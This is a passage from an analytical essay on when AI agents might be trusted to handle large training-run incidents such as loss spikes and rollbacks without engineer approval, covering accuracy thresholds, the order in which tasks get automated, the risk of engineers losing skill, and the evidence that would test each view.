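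The number of GPUs doesn't appear in the formula, because a larger cluster increases the GPU time lost to waiting and to mistakes in the same proportion. A small team with nobody on call at night therefore has more reason to let an agent act than a large laboratory with engineers always available. The formula assumes that the cluster is idle during the wait. If the job is still training, as it often is after a loss spike, waiting wastes less GPU time and the agent needs to be more accurate.

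High accuracy is hard to prove when there are few large runs. To show with 95% confidence that an agent is right at least 99.5% of the time, a laboratory would need to see about 600 decisions without a mistake. Training the largest K2-Horizon model required only 40 of the longer rollbacks in 450,000 steps, so collecting 600 would take 15 such runs. For replacing nodes, five correct decisions in a row would show with the same confidence that an agent's accuracy is above 50%.

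But engineers make mistakes too. If they approve or choose the wrong action 10% of the time, the accuracy an agent needs in the hardest case drops from 99.5% to 89.5%, and 27 correct decisions in a row would be enough to demonstrate it. Nobody has published how often engineers are wrong in these situations. Without that figure, a laboratory could refuse to let an agent act even though it was already more accurate than the laboratory's engineers.

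### How the work could divide

Some parts of the work could be automated early and others late. Ordinary software already replaces broken nodes at companies such as ByteDance, so much routine repair doesn't need to wait for better agents. Agents are now taking on monitoring and log reading, where a mistake usually wastes an engineer's time rather than the cluster's. Throughput tuning before a run should also be automated early, because a short trial shows whether a change worked.

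Writing new infrastructure will probably take longer to automate. Agents produce code quickly, but people still have to check it, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A bad change to training code can be worse than an ordinary bug because it might not raise an error, for example if it skips a gradient sum.

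Decisions about the model and optimizer during a live run would be automated last. Agents could still do most of the preparation by collecting evidence, testing explanations on spare machines and recommending an action. But an engineer who approves nearly every recommendation contributes little and may gradually lose the ability to spot a bad one. Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. A laboratory that hands over all routine incidents to agents could therefore leave its engineers poorly prepared for rare ones.

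This order isn't certain. If laboratories can train agents on small-scale instabilities, which take little compute to produce, and the skill carries over to large runs, agents could develop good judgment about loss spikes before they can write reliable infrastructure code. The only barrier to agents handling loss spikes in large runs would then be whether laboratories allow it.

### What would count against each view

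The view that training infrastructure work will be automated early would look wrong if agents could do weeks of other research work on their own while laboratories still needed as many engineers on call for each large run. It would also be weaker if agents diagnosed a few hundred confirmed incidents from large clusters no better than fixed rules using the same telemetry. A continued rise in the share of research that Claude leads wouldn't offset this evidence unless Anthropic reported infrastructure work separately.

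The strongest evidence against the view that this work will be automated late would be a run on more than 10,000 GPUs in which agents chose the rollbacks and changes without approval, and the run lost no more time than similar runs managed by engineers. The argument from difficulty would also be much weaker if agents that only watched ordinary runs diagnosed failures correctly more often than the on-call engineers.

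Chan and colleagues propose that companies track which permissions their AI systems have and how they use AI in high-stakes decisions. For large training runs, those records would show whether agents lack the ability to do the work or only the permission. If agents kept making good recommendations but never received permission to act, that would be evidence for the late view's prediction about permission and against its claim that the work is too hard.
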